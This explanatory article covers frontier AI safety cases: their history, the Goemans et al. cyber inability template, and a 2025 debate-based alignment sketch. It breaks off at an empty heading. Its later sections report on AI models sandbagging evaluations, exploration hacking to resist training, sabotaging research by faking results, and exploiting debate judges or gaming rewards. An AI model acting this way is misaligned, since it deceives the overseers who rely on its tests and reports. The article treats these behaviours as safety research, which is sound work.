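# Arthur Goemans's cyber inability template in the safety case research of UK AISI and GovAI

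## How AISI and GovAI took up safety cases, August to October 2024

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An early result was *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024), in which Arthur Goemans and six co-authors set out a reusable argument that a model is too weak at hacking to pose unacceptable cyber risk.

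Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation. The other four worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI had laid some groundwork with a research agenda in August 2024, as had five GovAI researchers who explained in October what a safety case for frontier AI would contain and who would use it.

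### Safety cases before AI

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces them to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil operators adopted them after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, and aviation, rail and defence have their own versions. AISI and GovAI both cite the UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which requires a developer to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

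Safety cases were partly a reaction against the traditional approach to regulation, in which regulators told companies how to design their equipment and then checked that they had complied. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. With a safety case, the company has to argue that its system is safe, and the reviewer assumes that it is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

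A company that wants approval can also write an argument that misleads everyone, itself included. Critics often point to the RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and the aircraft's original manufacturers had written a safety case declaring it safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, described that document to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that the air and ground crews had taken no part in writing it, and that the manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. He called this "paper safety". He also complained that people who write safety cases argue that equipment is safe when they should be asking why it might not be. He still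 told the engineers that safety cases, properly used, are invaluable.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had already raised the same worry in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She called it confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea oil for the British government, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted the point about bias but thought Leveson had neglected the remedy, a regulator with the standing and expertise to challenge what companies submit. He also found no support for her statement that offshore oil had suffered much higher accident rates under safety cases.

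Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found very little serious research on whether putting effort into safety cases makes systems safer than spending the same effort elsewhere, so data will not settle the question soon. The main study they cited relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, who are often positive about the method.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

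Safety cases usually present their argument as a diagram. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation and Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers can read it more easily. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a page from Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting a claim, and evidence as a reference to something like a test report.

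Suppose a cyclist claims that a bicycle is safe to ride to work this morning. No single test can settle that, so the cyclist breaks the claim into smaller ones: the brakes work, the tyres hold air, and the lights come on. In CAE, this step is called decomposition. It is sound only if the list leaves out nothing important, and the cyclist records that assumption as a side-claim. The claim that the brakes work is still hard to check without riding into traffic, so the cyclist replaces it with one that is easier to check, that the brakes stopped the bicycle within two metres in the yard last night. This step is called substitution, and its side-claim is that the yard is enough like the road. The measured stopping distance is the evidence.

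A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence offered. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguishes two kinds. Suppose a cyclist claims that her brakes will work because they passed a test in a dry yard. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. For example, if it rained overnight, the dry test is weak evidence of how the brakes will perform on a wet road. A rebutting defeater is a positive reason to think the claim is false, such as a frayed brake cable. The cyclist can test again in the wet or replace the cable, then add a new claim and new evidence to the safety case.

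The notation's defeaters partly address Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. External reviewers can catch this bias, but they tend to arrive late and only occasionally. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends that the people building a case search for defeaters systematically and record what they find, much as safety engineers already keep a log of hazards. A team that wants a particular answer can still do this badly, but reviewers can at least see which doubts it considered.

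### Four kinds of argument for AI

Before either AISI or GovAI published on the subject, four researchers had sorted the arguments an AI developer might use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, published that March, named them inability, control, trustworthiness and deference:

- With an inability argument, the developer says that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
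- With a control argument, the developer says that the system could not cause one given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring.
- With a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the system could cause serious harm and says that it will reliably not do so.
- With a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers, at least as credible as human experts, who judge the system to be safe.

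Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger. They also rated sixteen example arguments on whether a developer could make them soon, the most confidence they could give, and whether they would still apply to very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three criteria.

### AISI's agenda of August 2024

On 23 August 2024, AISI published its agenda, *Safety cases at AISI*, written by Geoffrey Irving, who later co-authored the cyber template. Irving argued that the models of the time lacked the capabilities needed for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue for their safety from capability tests alone. Much stronger models might need different arguments, and nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for them. AISI therefore planned to work on systems more advanced than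 any that existed, focusing on loss of control and autonomy.

Its main tool would be the safety case sketch, a best guess at the argument for one particular kind of system, often based on research that nobody has done yet. Irving's example is AI control, where developers try to contain a model that they do not trust. A sketch for AI control has to specify where the model runs, which mechanisms contain it, and what the red team (testers who attack the safeguards) may do, including whether they may jailbreak the model repeatedly. This detail lets critics look for holes in the argument, but an argument with so many guessed details applies to few other systems.

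A safety case template is a reusable argument structure that a developer fills in for a particular system. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a range of templates, from something like a standard legal will, where the thinking is finished and the user supplies the names, to a Microsoft Word template, which covers the routine parts and leaves the hard ones to the user. They meant their own templates as scaffolding, with enough discussion around each structure for an engineer to adapt it. Irving expected a combination of templates for breadth and sketches for depth to work best. In practice the two terms overlap, and Goemans and colleagues describe their template as "sketching a safety case" for cyber capabilities.

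The institute wanted to be a hub for this research. Its staff would write sketches, advise companies and research groups that were writing their own, and look for weak points in all of them. By August AISI had begun collaborating with two frontier AI companies, with Apollo Research on evaluations that use a model's internals, with Redwood Research on control, and with GovAI on the types of evidence a safety case could use. The cyber template also came out of joint work with GovAI. It addressed a more immediate and probably easier problem than those the agenda focused on, since it concerned hackers misusing models much like those already on the market.

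Irving listed several obstacles to writing safety cases. Every method of reducing risk from very capable systems depended on open scientific or engineering questions, so a safety case written in 2024 would have to assume the results of future experiments. A good case also needs negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safeguard, which means little without a further argument that the team was skilled and had good reason to try. Researchers also disagreed about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, whether people with AI assistance could supervise models more capable than themselves, and whether formal proofs of safety were practical. Some thought progress might stall before severe risks arose. Irving treated these disputes as a reason to publish sketches early, so that others could criticize them, and warned readers not to expect high confidence from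 the first ones.

### GovAI's paper of October 2024

Marie Buhl, Gaurav Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung approached safety cases from a governance perspective. In the process they describe, a developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer who is ideally independent examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, whether a company's board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues divide the safety case into four components and fill in each one for an imaginary model.

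| Component | What the developer sets out | Entry in the illustrative sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its deployment and the conditions under which the case holds | A model with one trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account; a new case falls due once capability gains exceed a set buffer |
| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 10⁻⁷ probability per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths |
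| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model crosses none of a set of capability "red lines", so it could not cause serious harm even if it tried |
| Evidence | Observable facts that support the claims | Expert views on where the red lines belong, capability evaluations, an external red team's report, and a forecast of later improvements |

A probability of 10⁻⁷ per year is one in ten million. Showing that a model failed a set of tests is far from enough to establish a probability that low, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim to have done so. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case with this structure would be sound, even for near-term systems. They thought real early cases might use a broad qualitative objective, or a proxy for risk such as a capability threshold, until the methods improved.

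Developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one before the AI summit of early 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had done so. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one and must go into more depth. Under a typical framework, a company adds safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. In a safety case, showing that the model falls below the threshold is not enough. The developer must also argue that the threshold is in the right place and that models below it are safe enough to release as planned. This is demanding because Buhl and colleagues considered the existing techniques for choosing thresholds to be at an early stage.

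Buhl and colleagues saw uses for safety cases with or without new law. Inside a company, a safety case could inform the decision to train or release a model, guide risk management afterwards, and help build trust with customers and governments. Regulators could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases for information only, without any power to block a release. They could later use the documents to judge whether a developer had managed its risks well enough, as nuclear and rail regulators do. Buhl and colleagues favoured safety cases over specific rules for frontier AI, because the field was changing too fast for anyone to specify good rules and because only a handful of well-funded developers would bear the cost. Rules do have advantages. They are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and for regulators to apply consistently, while a regulator who has to make subjective judgements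 about safety cases may approve bad ones or do favours for the companies that write them. As the frontier advanced, regulators could turn the best practices they had seen into rules for less advanced models.

Two of the challenges they describe are technical. The first was that researchers had not agreed on how to write a frontier AI safety case or what standard to judge one by. The second was that nobody knew how to assure the safety of much more capable systems. Buhl and colleagues did not see the second challenge as a reason to wait, because they reasoned that a developer that cannot produce an adequate safety case for a dangerous system should not deploy it.

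The institutional challenges resemble the problems raised by Nimrod and by Wilkinson's reply. Reviewers need enough expertise, access and independence to find the mistakes in a safety case. A company's internal safety team has the expertise, while an outside ethics board has more of the independence. Outside organisations could supply some of what is missing. Buhl and colleagues repeat Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that a regulator might also receive a "risk case", in which a third party argues against the developer. They advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have more capacity.

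They expected the first safety cases for frontier AI to rest on inability, the argument that a model lacks some dangerous skill. Developers were arguably already making this argument when they published test results, and the tests existed even if experts disputed their validity. But if capabilities kept advancing, models would cross the thresholds, and developers would have to turn to control, trustworthiness or deference, which lacked well-established methods of gathering evidence. By then the stakes would also be higher, and models might alter their behaviour to pass the tests. Until then, an inability argument was reasonable for a developer to write and a useful starting point for work on method. They cited a forthcoming paper by Goemans and others, including Buhl and Schuett, for the explicit structure of such an argument.

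## The cyber inability template, November 2024

Arthur Goemans trained as a lawyer at KU Leuven and is a former GovAI Summer Fellow, according to the Bennett School's undated profile, *Arthur Goemans*, which lists him as a research fellow at RAND. His co-authors on the template were Buhl and Schuett at GovAI, and Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Irving at AISI.

Goemans and colleagues chose cyber attacks because the near-term risk was fairly well established and researchers already understood reasonably well how attacks happen. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a model will not do something, and because developers already relied on it. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post that accompanied the paper on 14 November 2024, AI Security Institute staff wrote that they implicitly made this argument whenever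 they used capability tests to show that a system was safe. They hoped that writing it out would make it easier to see where people disagreed and where the argument might fail for later systems.

### From overall safety down to a test score

The template starts from a claim about the whole system and works down to a test result through decomposition and substitution, the two steps from the bicycle example. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that the sub-claims and side-claim should together logically guarantee the claim above them. They say that anyone writing a safety case should flag any step that only makes the claim above it likely, and take special care with it. Several of the template's most important steps are of this kind.

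| Step | Claim in the worked example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split overall risk by domain | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The list of domains is complete, and the separate risks are still acceptable when added together |
| Split cyber risk by type of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose unacceptable risk | Every attack is one or the other |
| Split conventional attacks into risk models | The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer chose the right risk models |
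| Substitute proxy tasks for the real attack | The system cannot lift the non-expert to a cybersecurity apprentice's score on two sets of tasks | The tasks and score thresholds reflect real attacks |
| Split by evaluation setup | This holds in each way of running the tests | The setups cover the ways an attacker could use the system |
| Substitute test results for ability | The recorded scores are below the apprentice's | The testers brought out what the system can do |

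Goemans and colleagues fill in the cyber branch and leave the split by domain to a future, complete safety case, which would also cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. A developer would have to say how it plans to release the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot take the model offline, so it needs more foresight when writing the safety case.

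The template does not put a number on "unacceptable" risk, though Buhl and colleagues had done so in their sketch a month earlier. Goemans and colleagues, with Buhl among them, kept to a qualitative threshold because nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Tying test scores to a probability would have suggested more rigour than the field had. They acknowledge that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Whoever sets the threshold also has to weigh the system's benefits, which the template leaves out.

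### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

The template applies its inability argument only to conventional attacks, which Goemans and colleagues define as attacks that use well-understood techniques already in use. A developer can list these attacks and test a model on them. Novel attacks would use speculative AI capabilities in ways that nobody has yet imagined, so a developer cannot write tests for them.

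For novel attacks, the developer instead shows that it will detect and respond to them. It provides evidence that it monitors the model, its downstream use and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from specialist firms and government authorities. It also attaches protocols for revising the safety case if monitoring finds a new risk and for quickly taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier language model releases had not led to novel attacks.

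Goemans and his colleagues name two defeaters for this part of the argument. Harm could happen faster than the monitors can notice and respond, especially if people are running their own copies of the model. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. The template includes no mitigation for either and leaves that to the developer. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a finished case would have to refute both or list them as residual risks.

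Feakins and colleagues object that this branch goes straight from a claim to evidence with no argument in between. Monitoring alone does not prevent an attack, so the argument would have to explain how quickly the developer can respond and why that is fast enough to keep the risk acceptable.

The two categories also leave a small gap. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used is neither currently observed, as a conventional attack must be, nor unknown, as a novel one must be. Goemans and colleagues treat the categories as opposites, so they consider it logically true that every attack falls into one or the other. A developer could close the gap by defining novel attacks as all attacks that are not conventional.

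### Starting with the easiest attacks

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank seven threat actors, from a non-technical novice, such as a disgruntled worker, to a nation state that can spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The ways of causing harm include spear phishing, in which attackers use personal information to trick someone into revealing secrets, and writing malware.

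The template's worked example uses the second-lowest actor, the technical non-expert. This might be a data analyst with some technical skill, little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Suppose she wants to find and exploit a flaw in the systems of a water company, which counts as critical national infrastructure. The model uplifts her if it lets her perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. The apprentice has the same budget and time, so the two differ mainly in skill.

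Testing every combination of actor, method and target would take far too long. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify the unacceptable risk models and test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if an AI model cannot enable those, it is unlikely to cause serious concern in the others.

This assumption is reasonable when a harder attack requires the same skills as the easy one, plus others. A model that cannot help anyone find a simple flaw will probably not help them find a subtle one. The assumption is less convincing when the model's usefulness depends on who is using it. The data analyst may get nowhere with a model that would save an expert weeks of work, because the expert knows what to ask for and can spot a wrong answer. Goemans and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss how to run the tests.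 They note that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent, a program that lets the model take actions by itself, and that the agent might be more capable than the attacker working with the model directly. A developer could check the assumption by also testing a few of the harder risk models.

The developer also has to justify its choice of risk models, for example by citing work from an authoritative outside body or having outsiders validate its own. One defeater is that governments keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, who may know about these methods.

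### Capture-the-flag tasks and the apprentice's score

A developer cannot test the model by letting a data analyst use it to attack a real water company, so it uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues chose capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a string of characters in a computer system and retrieving it solves the task. A computer can score the result automatically. One suite tests whether the model can find flaws. Its tasks range from locating a known flaw using a short description to discovering complex new ones that existing tools miss, and some could come from Cybench, an existing collection of challenges. The other suite tests whether the model can exploit flaws, for example in websites and operating systems.

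One way to run these tests is a human uplift study, a randomised trial that measures how much the model helps people with the tasks. These studies show most directly whether the model lowers the skill an attacker needs, but they are expensive and difficult to do well. Another way is an automated evaluation, in which an agent built on the model attempts the tasks, either alone or with some help from a tester. This covers attackers who build an agent instead of chatting with the model.

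Goemans and colleagues did not test a real model. The scores below are invented, and assume that each suite has 50 tasks.

| Who attempts the tasks | Flaws found | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert with internet search only | 5 | 3 |
| Technical non-expert with the model | 11 | 6 |
| Agent built on the model, with some human help | 13 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity apprentice with internet search only (the threshold) | 20 | 15 |

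These results support the claim that the model cannot uplift the non-expert, because every score obtained with the model is below the apprentice's. The model more than doubled the number of flaws that the non-expert found, but the template counts help as uplift only if it raises the attacker to a higher tier. If the agent had found 22 flaws, the results would not have supported the claim, even with an exploitation score of 8, and the developer would have needed a different argument, perhaps one based on safeguards.

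The claim would still pass if the agent had found 19 flaws instead of 13. The AI Security Institute staff wrote that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the thresholds. Near the thresholds, it matters much more whether the tests capture the model's real abilities, whether the thresholds are in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging.

Some defeaters remain even when a model scores well below the threshold. For example, a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or following a published task standard.

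They also warn that adding up scores may miss capabilities that come from combining skills. In the invented example, the agent found 13 flaws and exploited 8, but the two totals do not show whether it could exploit the flaws it had found itself. An attacker may need only one way into the water company, so an agent with a low total could still be dangerous.

The best way to set the thresholds is to have real non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks, but study volunteers do not have the same motives or constraints as criminals. If the apprentices give up early, the threshold will be too low, which errs on the side of caution, but if the non-experts using the model give up early, the model will look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. Developers can also ask experts to estimate how each group would perform, or test how well people can predict a model's results under new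 conditions.

### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A low score can also mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model could do. Goemans and colleagues distinguish "prosaic underelicitation", in which the testers do not put in enough effort or skill, from sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

The testers have to match the effort that the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably make, which may not be much for a data analyst with $1,000. For more sophisticated attackers, they should use the best available methods, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that helps the model work as an agent, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. The testers keep refining these methods until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and more work brings diminishing returns.

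They should then document the process and give the report and transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. Following outside guidelines, such as those of the evaluation group METR, gives some further reassurance, as does an audit of the developer's quality management.

People may still get more out of the model after its release than the testers did. Testers can watch public leaderboards for new techniques, but some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. A nation state might also have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that a moderate improvement after release does not make the model dangerous.

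In the invented example, the developer could require a score below 15 for finding flaws, five below the apprentice's 20. The agent's 13 would still pass, and it would have to solve seven more tasks to match the apprentice. Goemans and colleagues do not say how to choose this margin. Buhl and colleagues' sketch had included a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and software, but a developer would still have to forecast those gains. A margin also does little good if the tasks are a poor guide to real attacks.

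In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models were capable of strategic sandbagging, and they considered it less relevant to a safety case that dealt only with misuse. Their main safeguard was to fine-tune the model on successful solutions, which should make it show its real ability if it has been holding back. They argued that a scheming model could get around this only after a sudden and significant jump in capabilities, and that developers could look for such jumps by tracking performance as they scale up a family of models.

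Fine-tuning can still fail without any such jump. The model might be unable to learn the method in the examples but able to solve the task in another way the testers did not think of. Goemans and colleagues leave the mitigations for this to developers.

### Limits that Goemans and colleagues admit

The template treats each claim as true or false, although a developer will be more confident in some than in others. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each claim a probability and using these to estimate how likely the whole argument is to hold. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to hold and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. The claims in a real case would not be independent, so the calculation would be harder. A false claim would show that the argument for the model's safety had failed, but it would not prove that the model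 was dangerous.

Good data on human uplift were also scarce. Goemans and colleagues write that this makes an inability case less credible, because the thresholds should be based on how real people perform. They call for more detailed evaluations matched to particular risk models, and for a more systematic way to handle defeaters and identify which matter most.

Their definition of uplift covers skill but not the number of attacks. Suppose a model lets an apprentice attack a hundred water companies in the time it used to take to attack one. If each attack is no more sophisticated than before, the apprentice has not moved up a tier, so the model has provided no uplift. Goemans and colleagues also assumed that a human attacker would be using the model. They considered autonomous attacks by AI systems speculative in 2024, but said the framework might have to cover them later.

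A developer also cannot prove that it has thought of everything. The template includes several side-claims about completeness, and Goemans and colleagues assume three of them without evidence: that conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks, that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underelicitation. They describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. They suggest studying how to combine several inadequate sources of evidence into an adequate one, and how to update a case as new evidence arrives.

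### What AISI planned to do next

The template set out the argument and evidence a developer would need to support one of the capability red lines in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. In their post, the AI Security Institute staff called it a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities and thought the approach should also work outside cybersecurity. They added that a full safety case would need evidence about the developer itself, such as whether it had a good safety culture and properly trained staff. They wanted developers to start applying templates like this one to real systems and offered to work with any that did.

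The institute was already working on arguments for stronger systems. For models of medium capability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards prevented misuse. For highly capable models, it would have to account for the possibility that the model sandbagged its tests or tried to subvert the safeguards. The staff expected most of these arguments to still include some claim about inability. For example, a developer relying on safeguards against misuse would still have to argue that the model was not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

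## From inability to alignment: the sketches of 2025

A safety framework sets conditions for releasing a company's models, but someone still has to show that a particular model meets them. In February 2025, a post on AISI's website by Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, proposed using safety cases to do this. The post introduced *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, who had all worked on the cyber template.

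In the process the post describes, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for flaws in the argument. The red team either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The company can still use the safety case after the decision. For example, if someone posts a jailbreak on social media, the company's response team can check whether the safety case already allowed for it or whether the safeguards need to improve. According to the post, safety cases were most useful inside companies for the time being, though companies might later share them with third parties or publish them in some form.

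AISI also listed four open questions: how to word the top claim, which notation works best, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far arguments and evaluations generalise. Three months earlier, Goemans and colleagues had needed working answers to the first three.

### A research agent inside an AI company

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues in May 2025, turned to systems that could cause serious harm. They place it third in the order that Clymer and colleagues had laid out, after Goemans's inability template and a control sketch that Korbak and four co-authors published in January 2025. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe it as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, which they call an alignment argument.

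The imagined system is a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The company sends a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and does work that would take people one or two weeks. The agent returns something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. A second copy of the system advises staff but cannot run code, and would need a separate argument. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

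To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides which one wins the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a long program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value, and the two trace the problem to how a software library behaves. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed, without having to understand the whole program.

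The safety case has four key claims. Here ε′ is the share of cases in which the agent is wrong after training, and ε is a slightly higher limit on that share during deployment.

| Key claim | Evidence the developer would offer |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its policy | A proof that efficient models can reach one, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the debaters are not avoiding good strategies |
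| At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and trials of human judgement |
| The error rate does not rise above ε during use | Evidence that the company keeps training the agent on its live work |
| An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how much sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many bad actions to expect |

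Buhl, Pfau and colleagues write that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Each claim has gaps, and research since May 2025 has narrowed some of them.

### Whether training gets there

In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, if a debater never points out the flaws it notices in its opponent's arguments, training cannot reward it for doing so. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main obstacle to the first claim, though they admit that this is "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence for it blank.

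They want an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze the first debater and keep training the second against it. If the first debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. They strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model. None of these methods exists in a robust form, which they call a major gap. Much of the difficulty of alignment may lie in closing it, since a developer who could show that a model always uses the best argument it knows would have solved a good part of the original problem.

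Jang, Falck and colleagues concluded in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that sufficiently capable language models could resist training in this way. The same problem can arise without deliberate resistance if good strategies are too hard to find. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who have left AISI to found the alignment nonprofit Resolution, wrote in its launch post that debate is useless if the safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also argues that research on supervising very capable systems should centre on learning.

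### Flaws that neither debater can find

Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so the second claim relies on a hypothetical process called M. M would generate every possible argument and counterargument and present each line of debate to a simulated judge, an AI model that imitates human judgement. Running M would take far too much computation, so the developer instead argues that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

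The first half of that argument fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice, a debater, says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that she is wrong, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Under the older rules, her opponent Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, and her false claim survives because he cannot.

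In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had in mind, Bob gives probabilities instead. He can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. Alice must then choose a range and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She cannot find the factor either, so she has little to gain. The debate continues on the range she chose, and a human judges the last step.

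Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can avoid losing on average to a dishonest Alice while using not much more computation than she does. This works only if Alice makes few sub-claims at each step, because their bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim.

This protection makes debate harder for honest debaters. Bob can defeat an argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its parts, so Alice needs an argument that survives small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most δ of changing, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρδ of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results. A quarter of those results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies have positive results,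 one error among them is enough, and ρ is 50.

Alice loses on average when her argument is unstable, even if her conclusion is true. That is safe, but a protocol that rejects most research questions would not be very useful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not know how to show that questions in AI research are stable enough, and left that evidence blank too.

They also relied on a protocol that had not yet come out. When the preprint appeared, its main theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and fixed it. A developer who had cited the earlier proof would have had a broken step in its safety case without knowing it. Someone has to check proofs as well as test scores, even though proofs can look like firmer evidence.

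In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) then published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, with the odds weighted so that, if she is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. If each claim rests on 99 papers, ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in a single debate. About 190 debates would raise that to 95%, while checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

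The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question rather than only on average. Li and colleagues say that this kind of equilibrium is much easier to train towards, which would help with the first claim.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions without assuming anything about how they reach them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues had hoped that later protocols might relax the stability requirement. That now looks possible only if researchers can assume more about human judgement.

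### Whether the judges are right

Even a perfect imitation of M would be useless if M gave wrong answers. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but a debater could learn to exploit a bias that many people share. A debater might also use a term in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim would miss the change. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, may be hard to defend by argument.

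Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested non-experts on little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve it.

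Guessing would give 50%, so these judges were far from reliable. The test also differed from the sketch in that the judges read three short turns from each side instead of settling one narrow sub-claim, and nobody had trained the models to debate. The sketch uses an AI model as its judge, and AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

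Carro and colleagues also describe two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. Wells and co-authors found that this training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and co-authors found less reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) than with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and co-authors compared four oversight games and found that debate worked best, but that all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

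### How many bad actions the company can tolerate

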